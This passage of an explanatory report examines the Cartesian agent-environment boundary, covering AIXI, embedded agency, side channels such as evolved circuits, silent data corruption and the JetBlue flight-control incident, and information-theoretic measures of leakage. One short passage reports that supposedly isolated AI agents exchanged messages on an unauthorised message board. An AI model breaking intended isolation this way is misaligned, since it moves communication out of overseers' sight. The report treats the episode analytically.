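# The Cartesian boundary between agent and environment, and inputs that bypass an agent's senses

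## What is the Cartesian boundary, and why does no physical agent have one?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, and the environment is everything else that affects how well the agent does. Standard theories of rational agents assume that the two interact only through the information that the agent's senses take in and the actions it sends out. The Cartesian boundary is the assumed wall around the agent that nothing else can cross. According to *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, no event in a universe with such a wall can kill the agent or modify its processing. The universe can only send the agent sensory information, in a format that it reads.

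The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body act on each other but are distinct, so the mind could exist without the body. Similarly, an agent behind a Cartesian boundary exchanges messages with its world but is not part of it.

People, animals, robots and computers have no such wall. A drug in the bloodstream changes how a person thinks, whether or not the person tasted it. A power cut stops a computer without first appearing in its input. Researchers in agent foundations, the study of what it means for a physical thing to reason and choose, treat the gap between the theories and such cases as one of the field's basic problems.

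### Two machines and two tapes

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the assumption an exact form. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, as does his earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by a fixed table of rules. Each machine in Hutter's model has its own work tape for calculation. Two more tapes connect the machines, one that the agent writes and the environment reads, and one that the environment writes and the agent reads.

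The machines take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent writes an action $a_k$. The environment reads it and writes back a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number and can be very sparse. In chess, it could be +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it, and 0 the rest of the time. The agent reads the percept and cycle $k+1$ begins. The agent's policy maps its history (all past actions and percepts) to its next action. Here the policy is the program of the agent's machine.

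Hutter points out that the picture is symmetrical except for the reward, which one of the machines has the task of collecting. Without the reward, either machine could count as the agent.

Hutter describes the two work tapes as "mutually inaccessible", so the environment cannot edit the agent's memory, which is on a tape the environment's head never visits. It also cannot change the agent's program, which is on neither of the shared tapes. It cannot stop the agent, hurry it, or penalize it for long calculations, because the environment waits however long the agent takes over a cycle. The environment receives each action exactly as the agent wrote it, so there is no action corruption (interference that makes the action performed differ from the action the policy chose). It gets no information about the agent's reasoning beyond what the actions reveal.

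Behind a perfect boundary, an agent is exposed to a hostile environment only through its percepts. The environment can send misleading percepts or send none. Misleading percepts can cause the agent to believe falsehoods and lose every available reward, but the agent still forms those beliefs by its own unaltered rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this property to characterize a "Cartesian dualist", an agent whose actions adapt to what it perceives but whose policy is not overwritten by any event in the environment.

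### AIXI and Solomonoff induction

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent for an unknown environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment), print its rule for choosing an action in a single line. It is easier to follow in two steps. Write $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, that is, $o_i$ and $r_i$ together, and $a_{1:m}$ for the whole series of actions from $a_1$ to $a_m$. The first step gives a weight to each possible course of events:

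$$W(a_{1:m},\,e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second step uses these weights to pick the action:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, W(a_{1:m},\,e_{1:m})$$

In the first formula, $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, which takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input and prints a string of percepts. The sum covers all programs that would print exactly the given percepts, and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets four times the weight of a 12-bit one. In the second formula, the bracket adds up the rewards still to come, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. The remaining sums average over the percepts that might arrive, and each "max" stands for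 a choice the agent will make later. Averages and choices alternate because each later action can depend on the percepts received before it. The "arg max" returns the action with the highest score.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and one cycle remains. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0; under the longer program, the rewards are swapped. Left scores $2^{-10}$ and right scores $2^{-12}$, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 under the longer program, AIXI would press right. With more cycles left, it might also try a button partly to find out which program is true, since knowing this would help it get more reward later.

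The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, the sum that defines $W$ generalises Solomonoff's distribution by including actions. Without actions, the probability of a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over programs whose output begins with $x$. To predict the next symbol, one compares the weights of the programs that continue the string in each way. After 0101010101, most of the weight lies with programs that go on alternating. A program that alternates for exactly a thousand digits and then switches to zeros also fits, but it needs extra bits to store the thousand, and every extra bit halves its weight. Learning consists of elimination: a program that would have printed something else drops out. The choice of universal machine matters only up to a constant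 factor, because, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) sets out, any universal machine can imitate any other once it has a suitable prefix.

Up to a constant factor, $M$ is a weighted mixture $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i \nu_i(x)$ over a very large set of probability distributions $\nu_i$, those that some program can approximate ever more closely from below. Wyeth and Hutter let these distributions add up to less than one, since an interaction may end after finitely many steps. No term is negative, so if the true source $\mu$ is in the set with weight $w$, then $\xi(x) \geq w\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. If surprise is measured as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor who knows $\mu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, over a string of any length. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, that is 100 bits.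 Because the total excess is bounded, the mixture's predictions must become nearly as good as that predictor's.

The argument requires $\mu$ to be in the hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the agent can give nonzero probability. The guarantee does not cover a source outside that set. AIXI's hypothesis class is enormous, and includes programs that simulate an entire universe containing a robot and print the robot's camera readings. But such a program can affect AIXI only through the string it prints.

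AIXI itself is not in the class, because no program computes it. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI's actions limit-computable, which means that a program could output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, without any signal that it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter add that the problem may be harder than that unless one tolerates a small error. In physical terms, Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its world.

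Hutter reports that one scaled-down version of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The Cartesian boundary is a fair assumption in such games, because nothing a ghost does in Pac-Man can change the agent's program. In the same article, Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot, with a reward that partly tracks its battery level and the condition of its body. He remarks that without a teacher the robot would run out of battery. An empty battery would stop the computation, but AIXI's formula can represent this only as a run of low rewards, with more percepts to follow until cycle $m$.

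### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant call agents such as AIXI dualistic, and illustrate them with a character named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He doesn't need to think about himself, and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom, because he is not part of the world he is trying to optimise.

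Emmy lives inside her world. She has no function to feed inputs into, only an environment, and the environment contains her. The action she will choose is one more fact about it. She is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She consists of the same pieces as everything around her, so she can study and rebuild herself, and also damage herself. Agents like Emmy are embedded agents. (The word can mislead in the older literature: Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, and means only that it interacts with one.)

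Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents: such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of the environment. They warn against treating these features as separate categories, since each tends to lead to the others. For example, a world much larger than the agent has room for a second copy of it, and a copy is enough to make the agent's input and output channels no longer well defined.

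Suppose two robots run Emmy's program and have had the same experiences, so whatever one does, the other does too. Put them in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If Emmy's action is the movement of her own arm, defecting gets her a higher payoff whatever the other robot does. If her action is the output of the program, it moves both robots' arms, so she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The two-machine model cannot settle which description is right, because it is defined with one output tape, while the output of Emmy's program appears in two places.

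Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, raises a similar difficulty. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly before the agent arrives. If the predictor does this by running a copy of the agent's program, the program's output has already affected the contents of the boxes through the copy, rather than through the agent's own actions.

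An agent's theoretical guarantees also weaken when its environment contains a copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes cleanly separated agents and environments as the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning, then considers an AIXI whose environment contains another AIXI. No program can approximate that environment from below, so it falls outside AIXI's hypothesis class, and theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

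Copies make it unclear which events count as an agent's output, but they don't breach the boundary between agent and environment. Even if two identical machines were each affected only by their own percepts, it would still be unclear what Emmy's action is. Physical agents have a further problem, even when they have no copies, because the world can affect them through routes other than their senses.

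### Why the world also gets in outside the sensors

A physical agent has to store its memory and policy in matter, such as charges in memory cells or connections between neurons, and that matter obeys the same laws as its surroundings. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* makes this point about human beings, saying that the atoms inside a person are no different in type from the atoms outside. Under those laws, what happens at one spot depends on the state of the spots near it, including when the spot is part of the agent's memory. So wherever the surroundings can act on the agent, they help determine its next state. A sensor is a place where the designer planned for this influence and arranged for the result to count as information, but the surroundings also influence the agent at points of contact the designer didn't plan for. That influence may change a stored number or the rule that reads the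 number, or it may end the computation, as when an anvil lands on the agent.

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger describes Cai, an imaginary agent that believes it lives on a closed grid of three by three tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and its next shade depends only on the tiles directly beside it, not those diagonal to it. Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle. It sees a field of four colours, which it matches to its four neighbours using what Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses, revisable beliefs that link experiences to physical states.

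In this first picture, the Cartesian boundary holds because only four tiles can affect Cai, and Cai sees all four. But one tile with three shades cannot carry out Cai's reasoning, so the picture cannot be right. Bensinger observes that either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the world is more complex than Cai thinks, and that in both cases some causal pattern has to embody the reasoning.

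So let Cai be a pattern of tiles. At a coarse scale, it is a three-by-three block with a sensor in the middle of its left edge and a motor in the middle of its right edge. Twelve outside tiles touch the block, but only one touches the sensor. Cai's top and bottom have neither sensor nor motor, but the tiles there follow the same law as every other tile. If a tile above Cai changes shade, Cai's top row may change in the next step and its middle row in the step after that, and the middle row may be where Cai stores what it wants. This can happen without any colour appearing in Cai's visual field. A side channel is a route like this one, by which the environment influences the agent's internal state or output without using an input or output that the designer provided.

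In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues prove a result that locates the boundary between an agent and its environment. They treat an agent as a pattern inside a world that is local in Cai's sense and can run any program. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. A cell's state two steps later depends on itself and the 24 cells around it. In general, the boundary of any finite region in such a world consists of the outside cells that, together with the region, determine the region's state a given number of steps later.

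The agent has an input region, an output region and an internal region. Lewandowski and colleagues show that if the input region coincides with the boundary of the internal region for some number of steps, the standard model applies exactly, and the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partially observed environment. A physical agent can therefore have a Cartesian boundary in principle, if its inputs cover its entire surface. The single-tile Cai meets this condition, but the nine-tile Cai does not, because its input region leaves out eleven of the twelve boundary tiles.

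No robot, computer or animal comes close to meeting this condition with the senses it has. The condition would hold if we counted the agent's whole surface as an input, but then a hammer blow would be a percept. The agent's policy would have to include whatever the blow does to a circuit board, so it would no longer be the policy anyone designed.

The argument shows that side channels exist, but not how much comes through them. Casings, shielding and error-correcting memory are designed to keep the flow small, and for a chess program on a well-kept server it may be negligible for years at a time. But a casing is made of matter too and can only reduce the flow, whereas the wall in the two-machine model blocks it completely.

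### Physical, small and leaky

Discussions of embedded agency often conflate three claims: that the agent is physical, that it is smaller than its world, and that it and its world can affect each other outside its input and output channels. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) makes all three in a single sentence, which proposes a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. All three claims are true of any real robot, but one can be true in a theory where another is false.

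A physical agent's computation is a process in the world. Orseau and Ring first have the agent share storage with the environment, and then have the environment perform all of the agent's computation. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. The problem specific to physical agents is self-reference. If Emmy can work out from the facts about her world that she will not take action $A$, then the probability of $A$ is zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from $A$ divides zero by zero.

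A small agent has limited capacity, but it need not be physical or have a leaky boundary. One can write down a dualistic agent with a tiny memory facing a vast environment, and researchers on continual learning have done so by imposing explicit limits on the agent. The agents of Lewandowski and colleagues are finite, so there are patterns of input and output that they cannot produce, but they still have a perfect Cartesian boundary when their inputs cover that boundary. A small agent cannot assume that the truth is among its hypotheses.

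Whether the boundary leaks depends on the routes between agent and environment, not on the agent's size. If the environment's head could write on the agent's work tape in Hutter's two-machine model, the boundary would be gone, even though the agent kept its endless tapes. Orseau and Ring (2012) study a change of this sort in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. They observe that AIXI-type models assume a perfect memory of the whole history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can therefore modify it. They also show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

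More memory helps an agent that is too small for its world, but it does not help one whose memory the world can write to. In the two-machine model, the agent's history of percepts records everything the environment has done to it. A leaky agent's history is incomplete and may also have been altered.

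## By what routes can the world reach an agent outside its designed senses?

Side channels differ widely. Stray radio waves can drive a circuit that has no aerial, and a particle from space can change a number in a computer's memory. The list below sorts side channels by their effect on the agent. This grouping is for clarity and is not an established classification.

- A designed sensor responds to something other than its intended signal. If you press on the corner of a closed eye, you see a patch of light, though no light has come in.
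- Information enters the agent's internal state without passing through a sensor, and the agent's behaviour comes to depend on it.
- Interference changes the agent's processing, so that the same percepts lead to different actions.
- The environment destroys the agent.

These kinds overlap, and a single event can belong to several of them.

In computer security, "side channel" usually means a leak of information out of a system. A chip that encrypts a message may draw slightly more or less power depending on its secret key, and an attacker who measures the power can work out the key without breaking the cipher. In this report, the term covers influence that enters a system. Security engineers use a separate term, "fault injection", for attacks that deliberately disturb a chip to make it compute wrongly.

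### Flashes that astronauts see in the dark

Since the Apollo missions, astronauts have reported seeing flashes and streaks of light in a dark cabin, even with their eyes closed. Fuglesang, Narici and colleagues anonymously surveyed American and European astronauts for *Phosphenes in Low Earth Orbit* (2006), and 47 of the 59 who replied had seen the flashes. The true proportion could be lower, because astronauts who remembered flashes may have been more likely to reply, and a survey cannot show that a particle caused any given flash. Tobias, Budinger and Lyman provided better evidence about the cause in 1971, when they reported that people exposed to a beam of fast neutrons on the ground also saw flashes.

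A particle could produce a flash in at least three ways. It could set off cells in the retina directly, in which case a sensor for light has responded to something else. It could produce a faint glow in the fluid of the eye, in which case the retina has correctly detected light from inside the eyeball. Or it could bypass the eye and act on the visual areas of the brain, as electrical stimulation can. The astronaut sees a flash in each case and has no obvious way to tell which has happened.

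### The evolved radio

An electronics experiment gives a clearer case of information getting in without a sensor. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Paul Layzell designed with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from random designs, scores each one, and makes the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the better ones. Researchers often score designs in simulation, but Layzell scored his on real hardware. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches, which a PC could rewire in less than a thousandth of a second.

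Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). An oscillator needs power but no input signal. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left them out to see whether the algorithm could produce an oscillator without them.

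Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded oscillation alone, the algorithm had nothing to build on, so he decided to reward any strong output, even noise. For circuits with a measured frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output and $f$ its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples, and equals 1 if the frequency holds steady. The last bracket is largest when $f$ is exactly 25 kHz. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only $a$. Layzell chose that limit so that he would not mistake the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity for an oscillation. He had therefore already thought of one way the surroundings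 could affect his measurements.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope (an instrument that draws a voltage as a curve over time) showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their output was weak, between 10 and 50 thousandths of a volt, and its frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell suggest that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough to score well during a test, which lasted two thousandths of a second, and the scoring formula has no term that distinguishes generating a signal from receiving one.

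A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The evolved circuits got both from the board, whose printed metal tracks served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When someone held a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed. This is good evidence that the circuits responded to nearby electric fields, but weaker evidence that the PCs were the source of the signal, since the paper does not report switching them off to see whether the signal went away.

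The laboratory's instruments became part of other circuits. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a current path to zero volts. He confirmed this in a simulation, where such a circuit worked once he added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the mains supply was filtered. They worked again if the PC reconfigured the circuit, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits relied on some starting condition, such as a leftover charge, that only one switching order produced.

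A circuit diagram shows none of these dependencies, and most simulations would leave them out too. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot produce a truly new sensor, because its programmer has to specify beforehand which stimuli affect the agent and how. Hutter's two-machine model has the same limit, since it contains only the routes Hutter wrote down.

Bird and Layzell list three conditions under which a device can form new sensors. The device must be in the physical world, and its parts must have no fixed function and be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. They know of only one earlier device that met all three conditions, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and ran a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped. Pask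 rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which let the threads grow further. The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields. In about half a day, he trained one dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone without giving it anything like a microphone.

Neither the dish nor the ten transistors were agents in any rich sense, because they had no model of the world and no beliefs. But they show that a selection process that rewards results can use a side channel without anyone intending it. The device then depends on the side channel to work, so the channel is no longer a disturbance to it.

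### Cells with no wire to the output

The evolved radio's unplanned input came from the surrounding room. In a slightly earlier experiment at the University of Sussex, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson found an unplanned influence between parts of the same chip. A computer could reconfigure the chip's logic cells by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson let an evolutionary algorithm use a ten-by-ten corner of cells, whose configuration took 1,800 bits to describe.

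The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure intervals about a hundred thousand times longer than a cell's delay. The algorithm bred populations of 50 designs and tested every design on the real chip. The best circuit of the first generation output 5 volts regardless of the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

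Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, and these paths included only about half of the circuit. Next, a program picked cells at random, held each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept it there if the circuit still worked as well as before. Thompson had to help by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, because some cells had an effect too small for the program to detect. He could not hold the remaining 32 cells constant without making the circuit work worse.

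Some of these 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them, in the top left corner, did only slight damage, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though none of that cell's neighbours used its output. Thompson concludes that these cells affected the rest through something other than the normal wires, probably over very short distances. He suggests the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms, but did not establish which.

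If the wiring diagram describes the agent, these cells are part of its environment and influence it through a side channel. We could instead count the whole corner of the chip as the agent, in which case the same influence is part of how the agent computes. Either way, the diagram leaves out something the circuit's behaviour depends on. A model of an agent can be wrong about the agent's internal connections as well as its boundary.

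Thompson also moved the evolved designs to another part of the same chip, where the cells were nominally identical. The previously best design performed about 7% worse there. Another design from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations of evolution, performance was perfect again. The designs depended on physical details of the silicon that were not in the cells' specifications, but evolution could quickly adapt them to a new location.

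### When the processing changes

Temperature affected Thompson's circuit in another way. He warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved. When the chip's case reached 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop to 0 volts for a small part of the time. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The input tones had not changed. Temperature changed how the circuit processed them without entering through its input.

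Engineers design ordinary digital computers to resist such effects. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 as an electrical state, with a margin wide enough that small disturbances don't change it. But a fast particle leaves a trail of charge in silicon, and if enough charge collects in one cell, the stored digit flips. The size of the error depends on which digit flips. The number 5 in eight binary digits is 00000101. Flipping the last digit changes it to 4, while flipping the first changes it to 133.

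Many computers store extra check digits that let them detect and repair single flipped bits. Engineers call an error silent data corruption when no check catches it. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that Don't Count* (2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines were faulty and sometimes computed wrong results without warning. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting. Decrypting on the same core cancelled the mistake and recovered the message, but decrypting on any other core produced gibberish. An agent that checked its encryption by decrypting on that same core would have found nothing wrong.

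Manufacturing defects and particles both make an agent's computation depart from its policy without giving the agent any percept of the fault, although a defect is not an outside influence in the way a particle is. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on the training of a language model on about 16,000 graphics processors. In 54 days the training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta traced six of the stops to silent data corruption. That is about one such stop every 400 years for a single processor, so the Cartesian boundary can seem safe to the owner of one computer but not to the operator of thousands. The rate is a minimum, because it leaves out corruption that did not stop the training or that nobody traced.

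Corrupted data can also have physical consequences. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet, in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, according to the American accident investigators' record, reproduced by the independent search tool NTSB Reports (2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The journalist Wise (2026), in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, explains that the investigators ruled out turbulence because the flight recorder showed a brisk movement of the elevator, the part of the tail that pitches the nose up and down, which matched the forces passengers felt. According to a notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected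 it. It probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of a recent event had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", and it asked airlines to take immediate precautions. By 1 December, according to Airbus, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification. The US regulator's rule, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026), covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, and the agency estimates that about 550 of them might need a modified or replacement computer.

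The regulators are more cautious about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current European rule, calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor". Neither it nor the FAA rule mentions radiation. The record on NTSB Reports mentions a concern about the design of the ELAC's software and describes the investigation as ongoing. The radiation and software explanations may be compatible, because particles reach every computer at cruising height and the software's design could determine whether a corrupted value reaches the elevators. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), researchers at the Surrey Space Centre called the event "uncannily similar" to one on a Qantas flight in 2008, but wanted to know more before drawing conclusions. Airbus has established that radiation can corrupt this sort of data, but nobody has yet established that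 it did so on the JetBlue flight.

If radiation was the cause, the aircraft dived because of a value that no sensor had measured and that neither the pilots nor the autopilot had entered. This would be interference with processing if the agent is the ELAC, and action corruption if the agent is the autopilot, which controls the elevators through the ELAC and had not commanded the movement they made.

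Drugs affect people roughly as heat affected Thompson's chip. On Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a psychedelic mushroom. Its sight and taste are ordinary percepts, but after someone eats it, the active substance also travels through the blood to the brain and alters the computations the person does to think. The person may see strange things, and the drug can also change what they find plausible or important, and so how they judge what they see. Describing the drug's effect as false information from the senses would leave out this change in judgment.

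### Destruction

Destruction differs in kind from other interference because a destroyed agent receives no more percepts, while a damaged one may still get evidence that something has gone wrong. The other routes can also lead to destruction. EASA warns that, in the worst case, a faulty ELAC (elevator aileron computer) could move the elevator so far that the forces exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. One wrong number in the computer's memory could then destroy both the computer and the aircraft.

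A brief power cut is harder to classify. It stops the computation, but if the machine restarts with its memory intact, the agent loses only time. If it restarts from an old backup, the agent also loses part of its history, and the remaining history may not show that anything is missing.

### Messages between isolated agents

Some routes that a system's designers did not plan still pass through its normal inputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. The messages broke the intended isolation, but they entered each model as text through its normal input.

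Whether the messages bypassed a designed channel depends on what we call the agent. If the agent is a single model, every message was a percept and the Cartesian boundary held. The operators were wrong about who could write to the model's input, which is a mistake about the environment. If the agent is a model together with the enclosure that was supposed to isolate it, the messages came in by a side channel. If the agent is the whole group, the messages never crossed its boundary, because they passed between its parts. A particle that changes a number in a model's memory bypasses the designed channels under any definition that includes the memory in the agent and excludes the particle.

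## How can influence that bypasses the senses be defined and measured?

Once we have decided which parts of the world count as the agent, we can detect a side channel by trying to predict the agent's next internal state from its entire current state and its latest percept. Behind a perfect Cartesian boundary, no other fact about the world can improve the prediction, because the world affects the agent only through the percept. If some other fact does improve it, the world may be influencing the agent by another route.

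### The Cartesian condition

Write $S_t$ for the agent's internal state at time $t$, $P_t$ for its percept and $E_t$ for the state of everything else. The Cartesian condition is

$$p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, P_t, E_t) = p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, P_t)$$

where the upright bar means "given". Statisticians call this conditional independence. The agent may still behave randomly, as long as its odds don't depend on $E_t$. The agents of Lewandowski and colleagues whose inputs cover their whole surface meet this condition.

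We need to hold the agent's present state fixed, because an agent with many true beliefs is strongly correlated with its environment, and this correlation is not a leak. Two accurate clocks in different towns are correlated in the same way. You can predict either clock's next reading from the other, although nothing passes between them. But if you already know what a clock shows now, looking at the other one doesn't improve your prediction. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) uses the term "non-trivial informational closure" for a system that has information about its environment, but whose next state can be predicted just as well from its present state alone as from its present state and the environment together.

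Leaving out the present state can also hide a real influence. Suppose a memory bit flips whenever a certain bit in the environment is 1, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neither the environment's bit nor the memory's present value alone helps predict the memory's next value, but together they determine it. This function is called XOR, and *The Information Theory of Individuality* gives it as the standard example of a system and an environment that only jointly determine what happens next.

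### Measuring a violation in bits

The condition either holds or fails, but for a physical agent we also want to know by how much it fails. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If something happens with probability $p$, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is the average surprise, measured the same way we measured the surprise of Solomonoff's predictor. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in twenty has an entropy of 0.286 bits, because guessing tails will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

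The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is how much learning $Y$ reduces your uncertainty about $X$, on average. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and tells you the result. If the friend is always right, you learn 1 bit. If the friend is wrong one time in twenty, you are left with 0.286 bits of uncertainty, so you learn 0.714 bits. If the friend answers at random, you learn nothing. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

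The conditional version measures what $Y$ adds for someone who already knows $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}$$

The fraction compares how often $x$ and $y$ occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent given $z$. If they are, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The size of a leak is therefore

$$L_t = I(S_{t+1};\,E_t \mid S_t, P_t)$$

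Dropping the percept from this formula gives transfer entropy, which *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt) defines for any two processes and measures in bits per unit of time. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (Biehl, Salge and Polani, 2014) uses transfer entropy to describe a sensor that writes its measurements to a memory. The paper says that the sensor "appears" to control the memory, because the formula uses only observed frequencies, and actual control would require a direct causal influence.

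Transfer entropy from one variable to another can be positive even when the first has no causal effect on the second. Suppose that particles pass through a radiation counter and then through a memory chip. The counter's reading helps predict the chip's next state, so the transfer entropy from counter to chip is positive. But smashing the counter wouldn't protect the chip. It is a mistake to infer that the counter affects the chip, and it arises because we left the particles, which affect both, out of the model.

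### Critch's directed Markov blanket

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch avoids this mistake by starting from the complete state of the world. He defines a living system's boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. A Markov blanket of a variable is any set of other variables that, once known, makes the variable independent of everything else in the model. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the direct causes of a variable, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects together form a blanket. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can both make a lawn wet. If you know that the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. So a blanket for rain has to include the sprinkler as well as the lawn. (Whether such blankets mark real boundaries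 in nature or only features of a model is disputed.)

An ordinary Markov blanket is symmetrical: if it screens the inside from the outside, it screens the outside from the inside. It doesn't distinguish sensing from acting. Critch adds time and direction. His world moves in steps, and each complete state of the world determines the probabilities of the next. He divides every state into four parts, with nothing left over and nothing counted twice:

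- the viscera $V$, which are the inside of the system;
- the active boundary $A$, which the viscera mainly control, and which we can interpret as the system's actions;
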